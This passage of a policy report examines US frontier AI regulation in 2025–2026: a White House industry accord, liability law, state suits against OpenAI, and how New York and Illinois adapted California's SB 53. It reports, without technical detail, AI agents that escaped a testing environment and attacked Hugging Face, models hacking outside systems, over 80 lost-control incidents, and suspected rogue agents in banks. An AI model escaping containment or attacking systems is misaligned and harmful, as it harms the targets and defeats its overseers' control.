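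The companies agreed to have internal controls for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. An independent auditor would assess whether each company's controls worked, and a committee of the company's board would review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties.

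The original text had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some in December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

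On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which does not require audits. But unlike SB 53, the accord does not provide for fines, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

#### Does it cover enough of the industry?

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). If the industry consists of these eight companies, participation is 75 per cent, halfway between the two levels that Malhotra and colleagues tested. Participation is lower if the industry includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and close to complete if the industry means only the American companies with the most capable models.

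Most voters won't do this arithmetic. They will hear that the leading AI companies have signed an agreement at the White House, and may reasonably take that to mean the whole industry has signed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who came up with the idea and circulated the draft, described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". So although the accord doesn't strictly meet the condition, it probably comes close enough to have some effect on people who hear about it.

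Respondents in the environmental studies read that every company was taking the promised steps, and the accord falls even further short of that condition. Anyone following AI in September 2026 had reason to doubt that the companies could control their systems, which made a promise of self-policing less reassuring. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

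#### Did it hold back a federal law?

The circumstances fit Egorov and Harstad's model quite well. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were still discussing a draft that included a power to block unsafe models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Companies therefore had more reason than usual to expect a strict law when they volunteered.

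The accord's origin also suggests that officials were an important audience. According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came from a conversation at a state dinner the week before. Stan identifies the other person in the conversation as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote. That doesn't prove Zuckerberg wanted to prevent legislation. He said the accord was not meant to be the only thing the companies would ever do, and according to its text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

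The signers and their allies drew different conclusions from the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only a start. Basu contrasts this with the view of David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, who treated the job as done. An official who agrees with Sacks has less reason to support a law, while one who agrees with Amodei could use the accord as a first draft of one.

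So far there is little sign that the accord stopped anything. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had already stalled by the morning of the signing. Two days after the signing, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. Trump's position is a simpler explanation for Congress's failure to act than the accord, though the timing is suggestive. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported his opposition to regulation two weeks before the accord, and on the morning of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology.

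His opposition also counts somewhat against the idea that companies signed to avoid a federal law. If they expected him to veto one, they had less to fear from Congress. They may have been more worried about state laws, a future Congress or public anger, or they may have found it hard to refuse the president.

A better test will come when the new Congress takes up federal AI bills in 2027. If opponents argue that legislation is unnecessary because companies already have outside auditors, the accord will be having the effect predicted from the experiments, but it will have helped sponsors if they use it to show that compulsory audits are feasible.

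### Demand for AI rules since SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, doesn't seem to have satisfied the public's interest in AI rules. More than a year later, an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that a majority of American adults held that view.

That is a single poll result, and it concerns the pace of AI, not any particular rule. Concern was already high before SB 53. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, so the two results can't show whether demand for regulation rose or fell when SB 53 passed. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask the same people, or at least similar samples, the same question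 about a strict rule before and after it passed.

The midterm elections in November 2026 are better evidence that AI had become a political issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well, that the industry's groups had done badly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. But it thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, mostly for reasons other than AI.

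Candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, none of which SB 53 deals with. A voter could be completely satisfied with California's rules on catastrophic risk and still vote for someone who promised to do something about AI. Rising demand of this kind is therefore poor evidence of whether the disclosure law weakened demand for audits of frontier models.

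Even a clear rise in support for strict frontier rules would not refute the claim that a modest law reduces demand for them, because AI became much more capable in the same year and the safety failures of 2026 alarmed people who had never thought about frontier models. Suppose that support for compulsory audits was 50 per cent before SB 53, that these events added 15 points and that the law subtracted 5. Support would then have risen to 60 per cent, but without the law it would have reached 65.

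A rise in demand limits how much the reassurance from a modest law matters. Whatever reassurance SB 53 provided was too weak to keep AI out of the campaign, and a legislator deciding how to vote in 2027 will respond to actual demand, even if it might have been slightly greater without SB 53. This fits the bargaining model, in which a large enough shock removes the disadvantage of having passed a modest law first. A modest law's effect on demand is most likely to be decisive when opinion is evenly divided and nothing dramatic is happening.

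Comparing California with other states would partly control for the effect of AI incidents, since news of them reaches every state. But California has more people who work for AI companies, and its voters may differ in other ways.

An experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could tell one random group of respondents what SB 53 requires, tell a second group nothing, and then ask everyone whether they want compulsory audits. They could tell a third group that the law contains no audit requirement, to see whether Hagmann and colleagues' remedy works for AI. The sample should include legislative staff, because they are among the few people who already know the law exists and have some influence over what follows it.

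## Liability: why the supposed common ground is contested

A company whose AI hurts someone may already have to pay for the harm, even without an AI law. Liability often appears beside transparency in lists of rules that everyone can accept, and it depends less on a system's design than any other tool in those lists. Yet Senator Scott Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability bill and SB 53 as a transparency bill, according to the United States Studies Centre, and only SB 53 became law.

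Almost everyone thinks a developer should pay for some of the harm it causes. They disagree about what a victim should have to prove and whether publishing a safety plan should protect the developer from lawsuits.

### Negligence, strict liability and penalties

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and patients die. Under negligence law, their families can recover money from the developer if they prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the deaths. If the developer tested the model properly and installed sensible safeguards, it owes them nothing.

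Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness. The law already applies a version of this to defective products, although victims usually still have to prove the defect. A broader version for AI would make developers pay for certain harms no matter how careful they had been.

A state attorney general can also seek a penalty from a company that breaks a statute. The state may not have to show that anyone was hurt, but the statute limits the amount, and the money normally goes to the state.

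The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for precautions that no court would yet expect. Suppose a developer has taken all the usual ones, and its AI still does $100 million of harm in an average year. A new safeguard would halve that for $30 million a year. Under negligence the developer has no legal reason to buy it, because it already owes nothing. Under strict liability the safeguard would save it $50 million a year in damages.

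While California was debating SB 1047, LawAI, a legal research institute, published a commentary arguing for strict liability. It wanted developers to focus on making their systems safe rather than on stopping the Attorney General from proving a breach. It responded to the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

That answer is incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their systems. If an AI system brings society $300 million in benefits and does $100 million of harm, society is better off with it. But if the developer earns only $50 million from the system, it would lose $50 million by releasing it under strict liability. How often this would happen depends on how harmful AI turns out to be, so people with different forecasts will disagree about strict liability too.

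### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047 would not have created strict liability. A developer that complied with the bill and took reasonable care would not have been liable under it, even after a catastrophe. Negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so Brookings argued that the bill largely clarified what that meant for frontier models.

The final text from the California Legislature would still have changed the law in several ways:

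- The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence claim for damages needs an injury.
- Failing to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor would have been a violation in itself.
- Developers could not have used contracts to make customers give up claims under the bill or bear the developer's liability.
- If a group of companies had arranged its structure to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have made its other companies pay.
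- Developers would have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which would have helped victims prove who had harmed them.

The bill gave the Attorney General the power to sue for damages under it. Injured people would have kept their existing right to sue and might have used a violation of the bill as evidence of negligence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that an earlier draft went further in some respects. Under that draft, courts could have ordered a developer to delete a model and its weights, and a new state office would have proposed model jury instructions.

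The bill's threshold of $500 million in damage was part of the definition of the risks that developers had to guard against, and it did not limit when the state could sue. If a developer's carelessness had let its model destroy one small company's records, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. Yet descriptions of the bill often gave the impression that developers would face consequences only after a disaster. Brookings, for example, tied the Attorney General's power to sue to critical harm.

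SB 53 kept only a small part of SB 1047's liability provisions. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, but the law has no duty of reasonable care and creates no new claim for damages. Companies could accept its disclosure rules more easily because they could estimate the cost of complying, and several already published similar documents. They can't estimate the cost of a damages claim without knowing how large the harm will be. Newsom did not single out liability in his message vetoing SB 1047, but after the veto Wiener had little reason to put the most expensive part of that bill into the next one.

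### The suits against OpenAI

AI companies are still subject to other laws, even though SB 53 left out liability. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits are separate but coordinated and share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

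The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite AI agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

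None of these eight states has a frontier AI law like California's. They sued under consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from deceiving people about any product. Florida had sued in June, and its claims include public nuisance and breach of the duty of care, according to the privacy group EPIC. Private plaintiffs are using ordinary law too. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven suits in California courts with claims that include wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

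California has SB 53, but its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also used older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a flawed testing environment and attacked the company for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape.

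An OpenAI spokesperson objected that California's suit against OpenAI appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

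The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, 80 incidents would bring $400,000 in penalties, while counting one per misled customer would bring $5 billion if a million customers were misled.

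Criminal law may also apply. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reported in November that Arizona had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks. These cases are recent, and the civil suits so far consist of allegations. They show that states can bring such claims without a new statute, but it is unclear how many will succeed.

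### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Ordinary law can cost a company a great deal. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that covered claims from nearly every state over social media's effects on teenagers. But a catastrophe could cause damage far exceeding any AI company's assets.

Suppose a developer's AI has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of society's.

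If a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk, society should want it, because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. But it saves the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because it makes the developer more likely to have to pay without giving it any more money to pay with.

The problem disappears for a harm of $10 billion, since the developer can pay for all of it. Liability therefore works better against accidents of moderate size than against the disasters that frontier rules are mainly meant to prevent. It also has less effect on companies with less to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of only $1 million a year from the same $1 trillion risk. A company already close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from a larger disaster, and after the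 October suits, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) raised the possibility of bankruptcy even for OpenAI.

The corporate-structure provision in SB 1047 would have helped when a developer's parent company had the money to pay, but not when the whole corporate group lacked it.

#### Compulsory insurance

One proposed remedy is to require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay for some of the risk before a disaster happens. In the example, a premium that matched the risk on $250 billion of cover would be $250 million a year. This is five times what the developer expects to lose without insurance, but only a quarter of the expected harm.

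The premium encourages safety only if the insurer charges careful developers less. To do that, the insurer would have to inspect developers' tests and safeguards, much as a regulator would. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. An insurer competing for customers might also charge too little to cover the worst disasters, because those would bankrupt it whatever it charged.

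Developers may be unable to buy enough insurance at any price. A law requiring it would then amount to a ban on frontier development, which some people would welcome and others would consider the law's worst feature. The requirement could also shut out start-ups that would have been as safe as their larger competitors.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Another remedy, which LawAI's commentary calls for, is to punish a developer when it causes a limited harm that suggests a catastrophic one was reasonably likely. The developer would then pay while it still had the money.

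In the example, the developer's expected payment falls short of the expected harm by $950 million a year. If a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $9.5 billion each time would make up the difference. If such a lawsuit succeeds only once a century, the damages would have to be $95 billion, almost twice what the developer can pay. So the remedy works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes and victims can prove them in court.

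Juries would also have to decide how close an incident came to causing a disaster. The Hugging Face attack shows how difficult this could be. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so ordinary compensation might be small, but the state's complaint describes a danger to almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. Juries might disagree about whether the attack was a costly security failure or a near-disaster.

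The law also limits punitive damages. California generally allows them only for oppression, fraud or malice. Legislators could change that standard, which SB 1047 would have kept, but they couldn't change the constitutional limit. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a punitive award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times the compensation.

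### How disclosure can help a lawsuit

A safety framework can help a court decide what reasonable care requires. If one developer publishes a useful test and others adopt it, a company that skipped the test will have trouble arguing that the test was impractical. SB 1047 would have directed courts to make this kind of comparison, but a lawyer can make it in an ordinary negligence case.

A company that breaks a published promise may also have deceived the public. The eight states took this approach in October, when they accused OpenAI of marketing its products as safe while it accelerated safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s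 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

But this gives companies a reason to promise less and to write vaguely. It can also discourage them from reporting accidents. Suppose reporting an accident would lead to $20 million in damages. A company that hides it has a 10 per cent chance of being found out, and would then pay the same damages plus SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Hiding the accident therefore costs $2.1 million on average, almost $18 million less than reporting it.

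California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. This suggests that the public can't count on companies to volunteer everything they know, though it doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits kept OpenAI from disclosing the rest.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by keeping incident reports out of court while letting victims prove the same facts with other evidence. American law does something similar for plane crashes. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the cause of a crash in a damages suit, but victims' families can still sue the airline.

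### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some proposals would instead use disclosure to protect companies from lawsuits. The weakest version might let a company offer its compliance with disclosure rules as evidence of care. A stronger one might make courts presume that a compliant company was careful unless the victim proves otherwise, and the strongest might block the claim altogether.

California's SB 813 became the state's voluntary assessment framework in 2026. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a defense against some injury claims. Even without a special defense, a developer can show a court a favorable assessment as evidence that it was careful. This evidence should be more persuasive if the assessor tested the system than if it only read the developer's paperwork.

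The Illinois bill SB 3444 offered developers much more protection from liability and required much less in return. A developer that met the bill's publication requirements would have been liable for critical harms, such as mass casualties, only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to PPC Land, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol summarizing their tests and risk thresholds, among other topics.

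A developer could therefore have published a reasonable plan, carelessly failed to prevent a catastrophe and owed the victims nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection from liability". OpenAI supported the bill's approach, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

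Liability deters catastrophes poorly, which is one possible defence of the exchange, but it can still give developers a substantial incentive to prevent them. In the earlier example, the developer faced only 5 per cent of the expected harm, but that was still $50 million a year, or 50 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Immunity for merely careless developers would remove most of that incentive and replace it with a duty to publish documents that many of them already publish.

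The bill would also have accepted compliance with a substantially similar framework in another state. Companies might then have gained immunity in Illinois by complying with a disclosure law like SB 53, although California's legislators never agreed to grant them immunity.

SB 3444 does not seem to have had much support. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to a panel on AI and social media in February. The law requiring yearly audits that Illinois enacted in July was a different bill. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought SB 3444 had little chance of passing. He cited his group's poll, in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as Wisor described it, did not mention any safety duties in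 return for the exemption, so the poll probably overstates opposition to the bill.

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would move in the opposite direction. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs or inadequate warnings. Some claims would resemble negligence, but another would make developers liable for unreasonably dangerous products without proof of carelessness. The Attorney General and the states could also sue.

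The AI LEAD Act has no computing threshold, so it would cover a dangerous system that took little computing to train. It would also settle whether software such as a chatbot counts as a product, which courts in different states might otherwise decide differently. But a bankrupt developer would still be unable to pay damages, so the Act would mainly affect harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

### Does liability belong in the core?

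People with very different forecasts about AI should be able to agree on leaving ordinary liability in place. If AI turns out to be mostly harmless, developers will owe little in damages, though they may still spend money defending weak claims. If it is dangerous, victims keep a way to recover some of their losses, and developers have some financial reason to prevent harm.

Strict liability for catastrophes, compulsory insurance and large punitive awards belong with the stronger rules, because their value depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, a question the core is supposed to leave open. Supporters of these measures can still support a disclosure law if it preserves existing claims, as SB 53 does. Companies may want more protection than that, and OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that even ordinary negligence claims aren't fully accepted as common ground.

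Crowding out is also much easier to see when a bill grants immunity. Usually one has to guess whether a stronger law would have passed without the weak one, but an immunity clause removes a legal claim that victims already have, so a legislator can find the loss by reading the bill. If companies demand such a clause in return for supporting disclosure, sponsors would do better to pass no disclosure law that year than to accept SB 3444's terms. A limited presumption of care might be worth offering, but only to developers whose systems have passed a demanding outside test.

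## How New York and Illinois used California's law as a template

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on it. Illinois legislators wrote their frontier bill the following spring, when they could copy from both California and New York. If SB 53 limited how strict other states' laws could be, the evidence should appear in what New York's bill lost and how little Illinois could add.

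### The bill New York passed

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. The version passed that day applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

The bill would have required these developers to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. The bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk.

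Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing or complying with the law. The ban would therefore have applied to a company that used a dangerous model only internally. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of a company's risk assessments for internal use.

The RAISE Act also covered some cheap models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. A lab that had already spent $100 million therefore could not have avoided the rules by releasing an inexpensive copy of its best system. The rules would not have covered a start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million, because its spending would have been far below the $100 million total.

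### What legislators cut before the vote

Bores's original bill was stricter still. The version the New York State Assembly printed on 5 March 2025 required yearly independent audits as soon as the law took effect. Auditors would have checked compliance with the release ban and the safeguards duty as well as the paperwork. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers, and stopped developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers.

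Legislators removed all of these provisions in committee, before the June vote. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) still described the whistleblower section as part of the bill on 12 May, so they probably removed that section in the last month before the vote. Bores explained that his office thought state labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

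The change in fines was less clearly a concession. The March bill capped fines at 5 per cent of a developer's total spending on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 per cent for later ones. The June bill capped them at $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the cap on a first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million, but for one that had spent $120 million it rose from $6 million to $10 million.

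SB 53 can't have prompted any of these cuts, because Senator Wiener did not add the frontier rules to it until July. New York's legislators gave up audits before Hochul could act on the bill. The version they passed in June contains no audit requirement, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights later wrote that New York had initially passed one.

### A signature in exchange for a second bill

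A governor of New York can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The governor can also negotiate changes known as chapter amendments with legislative leaders. As MultiState explains, the governor then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes.

Hochul was in a strong position to ask for changes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote, and Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) called an override unlikely because the Senate no longer had a supermajority. The legislature also did not deliver the RAISE Act to her until December, almost six months after passing it. She then had ten days to act, not counting Sundays.

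On 9 December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a version that replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. AI companies had been urging her to follow California more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Her draft allowed 15 days to report most incidents and capped fines at $1 million per violation, The American Prospect reported. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, according to MultiState.

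The RAISE Act's sponsors had said they wanted a stronger law than California's SB 53, and City & State (2025) reported that lawmakers considered the governor's version too weak to accept. An anonymous source quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now "suddenly become the ceiling".

The two sides reached an agreement, and Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable, since the bill didn't specify which safeguards were appropriate or which risks were unreasonable. But courts apply similarly general standards in negligence cases, and she could have asked for definitions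 without removing the duties.

The second bill repealed and replaced the June text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or around 19 March, so New York seems to have had a release ban in effect for about a week. If legislators had refused to pass the second bill, the ban would have stayed in effect. But they had good reason to keep their promise to pass it, because a governor who can't rely on such promises will veto the next bill.

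### What lawmakers won back

The table follows the main provisions through the three versions.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | No ban |
| Duty to prevent harm | Appropriate safeguards | Appropriate safeguards | None, apart from following the developer's own framework |
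| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Same as March | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger; mostly for events that cause harm |
| Maximum fines | 5 per cent of computing cost, then 15 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
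| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No special coverage |

The final law is somewhat stricter than Hochul's first offer. Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline, which begins when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. According to City & State New York, they also changed the wording so that a company's safety framework must describe in detail how it "handles" each risk, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in California's law. This gives the Attorney General a better argument that a vague framework breaks the law.

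The new deadline covers fewer incidents than the June bill did. That bill would have made developers report a theft of model weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's narrower list of incidents instead.

The oversight office is probably the most valuable thing they won. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. It can write regulations and consider requiring companies to report or publish more, powers that California's law doesn't give the agency in charge. It cannot stop a release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may want to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity for almost a decade.

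Bores said the negotiations had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling". New York's law does go further than SB 53 on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but it does not require developers to make their models any safer.

On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendments, Gounardes introduced a bill to add yearly outside checks (New York State Senate, 2026). The outside reviewers would compare a company's conduct with its framework and note where the framework was too vague to check. They would also look for public statements about risk that contradicted their findings, and from 2029 they would need state accreditation. The modest law had not reduced the demand for a stronger one, at least from its Senate sponsor.

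### Illinois adds to the template

Illinois enacted its law much faster. Senators replaced the whole text of an existing bill, SB 315, with a frontier AI law (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026). The House then passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

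Most of the Illinois law's text comes from the earlier laws. The computing and revenue thresholds, the ten topics of the safety framework and the definition of catastrophic risk all come from California's SB 53. Illinois also adopted several of New York's improvements, including the 72-hour deadline, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and yearly fees for large developers. This is a reason to expect copying to spread stronger provisions as well as weak ones.

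Some of Illinois's choices favored the less strict version. It used California's "approaches" where New York has "handles", and its framework duty doesn't begin until 2028. It also followed California in barring local governments, such as Chicago's, from imposing their own rules on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts this with New York's law, which doesn't address local rules.

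Illinois's major addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. The clause closely resembles one that New York legislators removed from their bill in spring 2025, including the requirement to assess how a company designates and empowers its senior compliance staff. Illinois's drafters may have taken it from the New York bill or from one of the California drafts that included audits.

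But the same wording requires less in Illinois. Under both bills, the auditor checks compliance with "this section". In New York's March bill, that section contained the release ban and the safeguards duty. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, the section contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks, and a ban on misleading statements.

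### What the auditors will and won't check

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to have a committee of executives review the results before release. An auditor can ask for the test records and the committee's minutes, and should report a skipped test. But the developer can still pass if the test was so easy that it couldn't reveal a dangerous ability, because the developer did what it promised.

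A vague framework is even harder to violate. NYU Stern cites a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a violation of that sentence, even if the company never consulted an expert. Auditors can recommend improvements to a company's compliance procedures, but the law doesn't require them to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

The rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. Illinois does not accredit auditors, though New York would under Gounardes's bill. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

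Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit makes the companies' existing promises easier to enforce, though it adds no new safety standard. All three states can already fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but in California and New York the Attorney General first has to learn of the violation, perhaps from a whistleblower or after an accident. In Illinois, an outside expert will check for violations every year and record them.

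The start date is also two years earlier than the one in SB 53's abandoned audit clause.

### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to NYU Stern, the groups argued that mandatory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

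The objection is weaker against an audit like SB 315's, which only checks whether a company followed its own procedures. NYU Stern adds that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare. Still, the law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and if the field hasn't developed any for frontier AI by then, the first auditors will largely decide for themselves how thorough to be.

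OpenAI's endorsement was unexpected. Earlier in the same session it had supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from most liability for catastrophes. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who worked on SB 53, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) that he would have predicted a push to remove the audits and make Illinois match the other two states.

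Calvin accused OpenAI of working to weaken both California bills and of pressing Hochul to align New York's law with California's. A network of political groups partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also spent well over $1 million opposing Bores's campaign for Congress. Calvin thought OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like a deliberate change, perhaps because the company had realized its earlier tactics weren't working.

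### Reverse federalism

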